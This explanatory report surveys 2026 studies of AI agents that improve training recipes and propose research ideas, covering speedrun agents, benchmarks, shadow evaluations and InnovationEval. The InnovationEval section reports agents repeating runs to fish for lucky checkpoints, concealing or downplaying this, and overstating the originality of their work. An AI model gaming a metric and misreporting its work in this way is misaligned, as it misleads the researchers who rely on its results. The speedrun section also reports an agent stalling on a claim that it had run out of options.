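A correct proof holds for every n, so once a computer has checked it, nobody has to check it again for larger inputs. The November Fourier result comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program verify each logical step. Maier reports that a blogger rebuilt it on a single Apple computer in about four hours. The checker accepted the theorem and rejected a copy in which the blogger had deliberately changed the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3.

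A Lean check covers only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirmed OpenAI's formal proof about matrix multiplication with two separate checkers. One part of it concerned a special kind of network, so the audit added a formal proof connecting it to ordinary circuits. Proofs without a Lean version are less secure. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of them "could have issues", and OpenAI withdrew one result, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

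The claim that a new optimizer trains language models better can't be checked like a proof. It depends on the particular networks, data and budgets, so the only way to test it is to train models. Even careful comparisons give conflicting results on whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW in larger models. Rejecting a bad learning method can take a large training run, compared with a few hours of computing for a wrong proof. A good method may also look bad because someone chose the wrong learning rate. A model that can solve one open problem in ten with a reliable checker might do far worse when each answer takes a lot of computing to test and the result is uncertain.

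In one respect, proofs are harder to search for than learning methods. A learning method that is half right usually scores better than one that is entirely wrong, which is how AutoML-Zero gradually approached gradient descent, but a proof checker rejects a proof even if only the last step fails. Mathematicians can split a proof into smaller claims and check each one, but somebody has to choose claims that lead to the goal. The models did this on problems nobody knew how to solve, so they can evidently find ideas that work only when many parts are in place.

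The models also could not have recalled these results from their training data, as a language model can when it proposes Swish. The data contained no multiplication algorithm faster than n log n, and most experts who wrote about the question thought that none existed. The models were trained on the same literature that specialists had read, but found ideas that the specialists had missed for decades.

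## AI agents that improve training recipes

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. In the simplest setup, people set a goal and a metric, such as reaching a certain loss in as few steps as possible. The agent may then change almost anything else in the training recipe, which is everything that determines a training run: architecture, data, optimizer, schedule, loss and code. Unlike in AlphaEvolve, where a fixed program chooses what to modify and when to test it, the agent also has to decide which experiments to run, how often to repeat them and when to give up on an idea.

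By late 2026, agents could improve good training recipes written by people, and the best agent had closed four-fifths of the gap to a human record. Nearly all of the agents' improvements came from tuning or combining known methods.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a system called autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) lists its three essential parts: one file that the agent may change, one metric that a computer can measure, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

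1. The agent edits a training script of about 630 lines.
2. The script trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. The agent reads the score, in bits per byte of text (lower is better), and plans the next edit.

The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, which trained 11 per cent faster, so the gains carried over to at least one larger size.

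Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, the established name for automated search over models and settings. He replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The agent does have a much larger search space, and other researchers soon tested whether it uses that space well.

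### Autoresearch against ordinary tuning

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers repeated each run three times. A program extracted 14 settings from the script, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and people chose a range for each. The classical methods could change only these 14 settings, while one version of the agent could rewrite the whole script.

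TPE, one of the classical methods, estimates which values are common among good runs and rare among bad ones, and tries more of those. CMA-ES, another classical method, samples candidates from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to their scores.

| Method | What it may change | Average best score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | – | 0.991 |
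| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The best agent tied with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it fell short, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeats. A tie is still a poor result for the agent because, unlike TPE, it could have used a better architecture or loss if one had been easy to find. Perhaps the starting recipe, which already used Muon, had no obvious structural flaws, or perhaps five-minute runs are too short for deeper changes to help.

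The winner, Centaur, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every candidate, but on 30 per cent of the trials a language model receives the proposal, the current search distribution and recent results, and may substitute its own candidate, which it nearly always did. The combination probably works because each part makes up for a weakness in the other. CMA-ES uses no knowledge of neural networks, and the smaller language models tracked their earlier trials poorly. In two methods that relied on such a model, about half or more of the trials ran out of memory, roughly as many as with random choice, even though the model's input included every earlier failure.

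### Ten thousand runs on the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have been improving its recipes since 2024. Four official records credit an agent. METR (2026) points out that specific teams had built the systems behind them for this kind of work. Their gains were small. *Aster* (2026) reports that the Aster system needed eight attempts to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and that the Hiverge and Locus records had improved the time by 1.3 and 0.9 per cent.

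The company Prime Intellect gave general-purpose coding agents a different version of the contest, in which the model, data and architecture are fixed and entrants may change only the optimizer, starting weights, schedules and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work in May by two agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours.

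| Round | What the agents started from | Claude Code (steps) | Codex (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The benchmark and public human submissions | 3,100 | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| Novelty | As before, but every idea had to pass a novelty check | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second | Results and ideas from both earlier rounds | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | As before, plus newer human submissions | 2,930 | 2,950 |

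The human record at the time was 2,990 steps, so Claude Code beat it by 2 per cent. But both agents' final recipes relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had just published. Claude Code found it only because someone restarted the agent after it had stopped working, and it then looked at the public submissions again. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

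The novelty round is the most direct test of invention in this experiment. The agents produced plenty of ideas but could not make any of them work. This doesn't prove that all the ideas were bad, because the agents tested carelessly. They often tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, so they gave up on promising methods too early. Prime Intellect gives SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, as an example from the first round. By the third round, both agents' best recipes used it for some of the weights.

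The agents also kept adding parts and rarely removed any. When the team had Claude Code remove the parts of its recipe one at a time and readjust some settings, this saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. About 74 hours passed between Codex's first test of NorMuon, which evens out the rows of a matrix after Muon's main operation, and its first test of MuonEq, which does much the same before that operation.

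People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules, restart an agent or tell it to stop concentrating on one method. Claude Code repeatedly reported that it had run out of options and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours in the first round. The agents therefore did not set the record fully autonomously, though they did nearly all the experimental work.

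### The same contest without the internet

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with newer models and no internet access. It launched 153 runs with 18 models, giving each run a machine with eight GPUs. Agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim by then was 2,600 steps. To count as a record, a recipe had to reach an average loss below 3.27859 over eight training runs with fixed seeds. This threshold was slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28, so that a recipe would pass by luck alone only about once in a thousand tries.

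Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. Its share of the gap is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7 per cent

The table gives the best run for several of the models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed (%) | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
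| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

Fable 5's run was also the longest, and after a day it had closed only 41 per cent of the gap. At that point it was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the 54 steps that typically separated two runs of the same model. The team usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so these results are best cases. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led when models were compared at equal time, number of experiments or output tokens, and the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise.

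GPT-5.5 needed 2,950 steps in May, when it could draw on human submissions, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. It had much less time in August, so the loss of human ideas explains only part of the difference. Fable 5 also had no access to submissions, but it needed only 2,726 steps, about 200 fewer than the best agent in May. Some of the relevant research may have been in its training data, but a model that only copied the public record of May would have needed many more steps.

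None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The useful changes were all close to published ones: better ways of rescaling the gradient, upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end. On the four-grade scale, the recipes are recombinations with a lot of tuning. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and could not tell whether it came from the contest or from a limit of the models. Blocking the internet, including access to papers, had made the models only slightly more creative.

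According to Prime Intellect, agents on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench get about 2.7 days on eight GPUs without internet access, and they recover less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. That percentage can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 81.7 per cent, because the two tests measure agents against different stretches of human work, but people were still ahead in both.

### How strong models ran their experiments

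Almost all the models in the August experiment found the same good ideas, but they differed in how well they tested them. A small improvement is easy to miss because the loss varies from run to run, and an idea that fails with one recipe may work with another.

Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after a single run, or treated failures caused by their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 rejected one useful technique twice in this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and did eight runs only when a record seemed likely.

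The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of relying on the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

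The best agents also revisited old results. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two parts that had produced its previous record, because a newer part had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest of an old idea saved 31 steps. Revisiting old results gives these agents an advantage over random mutation, although the individual changes in Fable 5's pairs were familiar.

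Kimi K3 also tested part of the theory behind Muon, which uses a polynomial to roughly equalize the singular values of a matrix. The agent searched for better constants for the polynomial and found a set that, with six passes, brought every singular value to within 0.001 of one in exact arithmetic. But training with these constants gave a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. The agent correctly rejected them because only the loss counted.

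### Specialist agents with a shared log

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University divided the work among several agents, each responsible for one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the data. All the agents could read a shared log of earlier ideas, code changes, scores and failures. Once the search started, no person chose an experiment or repaired a failed one.

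| Task | Goal | Trials | Start | Result | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Lowest bits per byte from a model and code that fit in 16 megabytes | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 | Highest score on a set of language benchmarks within a time limit | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Shortest training time to 96 per cent accuracy | 97 | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | 4.59% |

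Only 45 of the 1,197 trials improved on the best recipe so far. The large gain on NanoChat began with a software problem. Most layers used short-range attention, which the fastest code did not support. An agent switched every layer to full attention, which ran faster despite doing more work in principle. Other agents used the time this saved to train on much more text, raising the ratio of text to model size from 12 to 130. By trial 25 the score was 0.2241, and the next 175 trials added only 0.0003. The agents diagnosed the problem and followed it up well, but most of the improvement came from training on more text.

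In a test on Parameter Golf with 200 trials, the agents found 16 improvements with the shared log and three without it, even though the agents without it could still see the current best score. Part of the benefit came from knowing that the best recipe was close to the time limit for evaluation, which only the log showed. Without the log, 61.5 per cent of the trials exceeded the limit, compared with 19 per cent with it.

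Ning and colleagues classify 13.1 per cent of all trials, including crashes, as architecture changes. This figure doesn't measure how much those changes contributed to the gains. It is a minimum, because agents responsible for other parts sometimes changed the network's structure too. One proposal was a Bigram Hash Embedding, which METR graded as deep when it appeared in the speedrun. Because the agents could search the web, this proposal shows that they can find and transfer a good idea, but not that they can invent one. The researchers report no invention comparable to the Transformer.

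Contests can reward people for this much tuning too, so it would be unfair to call it a weakness peculiar to agents. Parameter Golf, a public contest run by OpenAI, rewarded tuning because it had a strict size limit and allowed only ten minutes of training. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some of the strongest entries came from careful tuning of existing components.

### How often agents change the learning method

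Three benchmarks cover more kinds of machine learning. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the code, which then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 means the result matches the original algorithm's, and a score of 1 means it reaches the best value the metric allows.

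The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original code. The best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These low scores look worse than they are, because a score of 1 often requires perfection. On one task, for instance, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters would have to solve every problem on a hard programming test.

Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions. In 122 of them, the agent had changed how the model learns by altering the loss, the source of correct answers, the update rule or the data. The rest changed only settings such as training length, learning rates or which version of the model to keep. The first group scored 0.226 on average and the second 0.126. Stronger systems made changes of the first kind more often, so the gap can't be due entirely to the kind of change. Agents changed how the model learns in 8 per cent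 of submissions at their lowest reasoning setting and in 64 per cent at their highest.

Some of these changes were drastic. In one task, the original code trained a language model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the model succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves, which raised the success rate to 100 per cent. In another task, the original code removed weights from a trained network without further training, which left it with a perplexity of 53.4. One agent added two rounds of training to make the smaller network imitate the original, and the perplexity fell to about 13.

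The puzzle solution replaced the learning signal, which is one of the three parts of a paradigm. But learning by imitation is decades old, so the solution counts as a recombination. It also works only when a program can compute the right moves, and reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody can compute them.

In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve recommender systems, which choose what to show a shopper or viewer. The agents improved results by an average of 16.1 per cent across six tasks. The researchers sorted 4,425 of the agents' experiments by what each one changed. Of these, 59.0 per cent combined the predictions of several models, 26.2 per cent adjusted settings and 6.6 per cent changed the training procedure. Only 8.3 per cent changed the algorithm itself, through new input features, a new architecture or a new loss.

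The three studies count different things, which explains much of the spread in their figures.

| Study | What it counts | Share with a deeper change |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Experiments that change features, architecture or loss | 8.3% |
| Ning and colleagues | Submitted trials labelled as architecture | 13.1% |
| Chi and colleagues | Final submissions that change how the model learns | 46.4% |

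A final submission can contain the results of dozens of experiments, so it is more likely than a single experiment to include at least one deep change. An agent can also average the predictions of hundreds of combinations of finished models in the time it takes to train one new network. The 8.3 per cent is therefore a better measure of which experiments agents ran than of where the gains came from.

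Tian and colleagues then tested whether a lack of good ideas was holding agents back. They gave one agent a library of techniques from published papers and winning competition entries, which improved its results by 14.2 per cent on average. Asking the same agent to brainstorm eight ideas and choose the best few barely helped. The agent could evidently implement good ideas that it had failed to propose, even though they were already public. The test used only DeepSeek V4 Flash, a relatively weak model, and stronger models might need the library less.

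*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to reward only new methods. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent could change one component, such as the loss or the optimizer. It could read the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method had to work in several settings. On average, the best human methods scored 42.6 and the best agent, which used Opus 4.6, scored 36.0. The agent scored higher in some areas, with 50.1 against 41.3 in optimization and theory, and 45.6 against 41.7 in robotics. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined the human methods they had been shown and rarely explained why a new part should help.

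Each agent could run only three tests per task, compared with hundreds of experiments in a run like Fable 5's. But when Lyu and colleagues let the agents divide a fixed amount of computation among smaller and larger trial runs, as human researchers do, four of the five agents did worse. This comparison covered five language-model tasks. The result may already be out of date, because the models were older than Fable 5 and Opus 5, whose main strength in the speedrun was this kind of judgement.

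### Results that point further

Two results from late 2026 are more favourable to agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In one respect this is a stronger result than a speedrun record, because the agents competed with experts on a problem of practical importance. However, a method can beat an expert's idea without being new. Far fewer people have probably tried to optimize these measures than have worked on the speedrun, which would leave more easy improvements to find.

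The other result is closer to a new way of learning. In November, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) described an agent that changes a network during training. The agent reads the network's internal state, looks for something the network is failing to learn, writes a small program to deal with it, and inserts that program into the network as an extra layer, called a code layer. Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network and also adjusts how much the network relies on the code layer.

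The company trained a network to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes. The network failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33 to 79 per cent. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent for its own network and raised the network's accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64 to 71 per cent. The company calls these early results.

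Exact programs suit the first task because a correct program for an algorithm works on inputs of any size. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agent writing its existing knowledge of algorithms directly into the network. That would still be useful, but less so for tasks that nobody can express as a short program, such as recognizing a face.

Networks that grow during training date back to at least 1990, and researchers have often combined neural networks with hand-written programs. The new element is an agent that diagnoses the network and writes the programs while the network learns. On the four-grade scale, code layers are at least a good candidate for a new component. They come closer to a new paradigm than the speedrun recipes do, because the system adjusts its own code as well as its weights, and some of the changes are guided by an agent's diagnosis instead of a gradient.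 But people at doubleAI chose this approach, and the agent worked within it.

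## AI agents that choose their own research ideas

The agents in the previous section worked towards goals that people had chosen. A speedrun agent doesn't have to decide whether training a small language model faster is worthwhile, and the loss after each run shows whether it has made progress. Much research has no such score, and researchers have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognize when an approach has failed. These skills matter for finding a new learning paradigm, because its early versions might do worse than existing methods on every standard metric.

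Agents are currently much worse at these decisions than at improving a given metric. In the most detailed test so far, they proposed sensible ideas and did nearly all the programming, but dropped the ideas too early and drew conclusions that their experiments did not support.

### The AI Scientist

The Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist in 2024 to carry out every stage of a machine learning project. The first version modified code templates that people had written. The second, from 2025, needs no template:

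1. A language model proposes ideas on a broad topic and searches a database of papers to check that they are new.
2. It writes a first experiment, repairs the code if it crashes, and tries several variations. The experiments form a tree, and the system extends the most promising branches.
3. It tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
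4. It writes the paper, and a model that can read images checks the figures.

With the organizers' consent, Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The paper proposed an extra term in the loss, meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the term did not help.

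This was an achievement for a system that wrote its own code and text, but the workshop was much easier to get into than the main conference, accepting about 70 per cent of submissions compared with about 32 per cent. At the workshop's rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted, and people had picked these three from a larger number of papers.

Peer review is also a noisy test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments in which two NeurIPS conference committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Intology reported in 2025 that a paper by its Zochi system had been accepted to the main proceedings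 of ACL, a large conference on language technology, where the standard is higher than at a workshop. People had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

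The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asks whether one can describe and control a chatbot's personality through changes to its weights, one for each trait. The TabPFN paper concerns networks that make predictions from a table of examples. It asks how to detect that such a network has become inaccurate on new data when nobody knows the right answers yet. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPUs and full internet access.

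| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

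The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the individual results were probably right, but they could not support such a general conclusion.

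Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires.
- They did not respond creatively to flaws in their research design.
- They changed details but never started again from scratch.
- They used their time and money badly.
- They gradually stopped following instructions.

Criticism alone did not help. The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

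The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between places, an improvement on the mostly artificial shifts in the first run. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began testing one on a larger scale. The team judged that this agent had also made no novel contribution, so the failures were not limited to one model.

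Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The instructions required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Twelve of the project's collaborators, not all of whom shared that view, had estimated beforehand the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

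The study also has no human comparison. The original authors had months, and a person with six days might also have produced a bad paper. But the deadline doesn't fully explain the agents' poor results, because they left time and money unused.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), team members Kapoor and Narayanan explain why this weakness could matter for the pace of AI progress. A huge speedup in one part of the work achieves little overall if the rest stays slow, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving known metrics, the failures in the shadow evaluations matter less.

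### InnovationEval

InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, falls between a speedrun and open-ended research. People choose the goal and the metric, but the agent has to invent a training technique that helps as much as one from a recent human paper. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which gives a language model feedback on its own attempts, then trains it so that the answers it gives without the feedback move closer to those it would give with it.

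*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method as a baseline, but no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch also tested newer models that had probably memorized the paper, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 its full text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
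| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's improvement |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Best score, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO, gave it up after several bad results |
| Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Below SDPO |

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the improvement. But its method slowed training, and some of its gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. The figure falls to 15 per cent when the comparison uses similar training times and leaves out the lucky repeats. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

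Fable 5 also repeated runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention its repeats at all. The August speedrun's rule about fixed seeds guarded against such repeats. Both agents also overstated the originality of their techniques. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents readily gave up attractive claims that their experiments did not support. Having a number to beat may have encouraged the cheating, though the shadow evaluations also used different models and instructions.

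Epoch's answer to the question in the title is "not yet". The low scores only partly measure invention, because models that already knew the answer could not fully reproduce it either. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it was a success that most human research projects with the same budget would probably not have matched. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back here, although it did best in the speedrun. InnovationEval covers one technique with a handful of runs, so it can't show how the models would do on a typical problem. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

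### How varied are the ideas?

Larger studies compare ideas without running the experiments. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to wireless networks. For each idea, the agent received five related papers and had to propose something new. Four of the five systems could also search for more papers.

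A separate model turned each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar vectors. Tang and Yang then measured how far apart two texts were:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their vectors

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
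| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were, and they stayed closer to the papers they started from. Only 10.5 per cent had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 per cent introduced a new method. In computer science, the agents almost always kept a question from the starting papers. Tang and Yang give no comparable figures for human papers, most of which probably also apply new methods to old questions.

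The second row of the table partly reflects how the study chose its human papers. Each human paper needed to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while the agents had to build on all five. The instructions also affected how varied the ideas were. Agent Laboratory, a system that asks for ideas "unlike anything seen before", reached an average distance of 0.382, compared with 0.265 for a plain request to a language model. Four of the five models were small, with at most 35 billion parameters, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. Even ideas from different models were closer together than the human papers were.

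Similarity between texts is only a rough measure of similarity between ideas. A paper announcing that integer multiplication takes slightly fewer than n log n steps would use nearly the same words as the 2019 paper that reached n log n. Their vectors would therefore be close, even though most experts thought the new result was impossible. Muon's developers moved momentum from after the matrix operation to before it, which would barely change an abstract. An agent could also score well on novelty by applying a standard method to an unusual subject.

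Writing style could also make the ideas look more alike than they are, because language models tend to write in similar ways. But style can't easily explain why the ideas stayed so close to the starting papers. People wrote those papers, so a difference in style should have made the ideas look further from them.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, avoided this problem by sorting ideas into types. They used a language model to identify the four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. Nine models then proposed their own ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also labelled every idea, human or AI, by the gap it addressed and the kind of contribution it made.

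Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas aimed to link separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 23 to 39 per cent of the models' ideas and 5 per cent of the human ones. People more often proposed explaining a result, measuring something or identifying a risk.

The prompt encouraged this by directing the models to find gaps across a handful of papers. The human ideas had also been through experiments and peer review, which probably removed many vague proposals to combine two fields. And the study compares each model with thousands of researchers, any one of whom may also have a favourite kind of idea. But a narrow range matters more for a model than for a person, because a single model could propose ideas for thousands of projects.

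Many of the ideas looked good individually. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were rated less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones, though the rater was again a language model.

### Which ideas are worth pursuing?

In earlier studies, reviewers sometimes rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Afterward, scores for the AI ideas fell more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. The model was older than those in the shadow evaluations, but the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons based only on proposals.

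An agent that could recognize good proposals could generate hundreds and keep the best. TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures this ability on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better in 60 per cent of cases, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would give anything from about 40 to 60 per cent, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near 50 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50. GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree proof that month, so a model can evidently be good at solving a given problem without being good at choosing one.

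Finished papers are somewhat easier to judge, but the results are still mixed. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers found the most serious flaws but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the flaws as about equally important. Since both papers were bad, the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an external tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool is unreliable on its own, and that a lack of computing power is not holding automated research back.

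### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

These studies measure what current agents do. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that language models lack something that fundamental discoveries require, however much computation they have. The paper builds on a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. The argument has six steps.

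1. There are three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result.
2. Language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction.
3. Induction could not have produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly, and astronomers had blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce.
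4. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from, and the axioms were what was missing.
5. Einstein found them by abduction. He used thought experiments rooted in physical sensation, which led him to the idea that acceleration mimics gravity.
6. Language models can't simulate physical experience in this way, so they can't make the jump.

Zahavy concludes that AI needs world models, which simulate a physical environment. He still thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and could also detect that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of absolute time.

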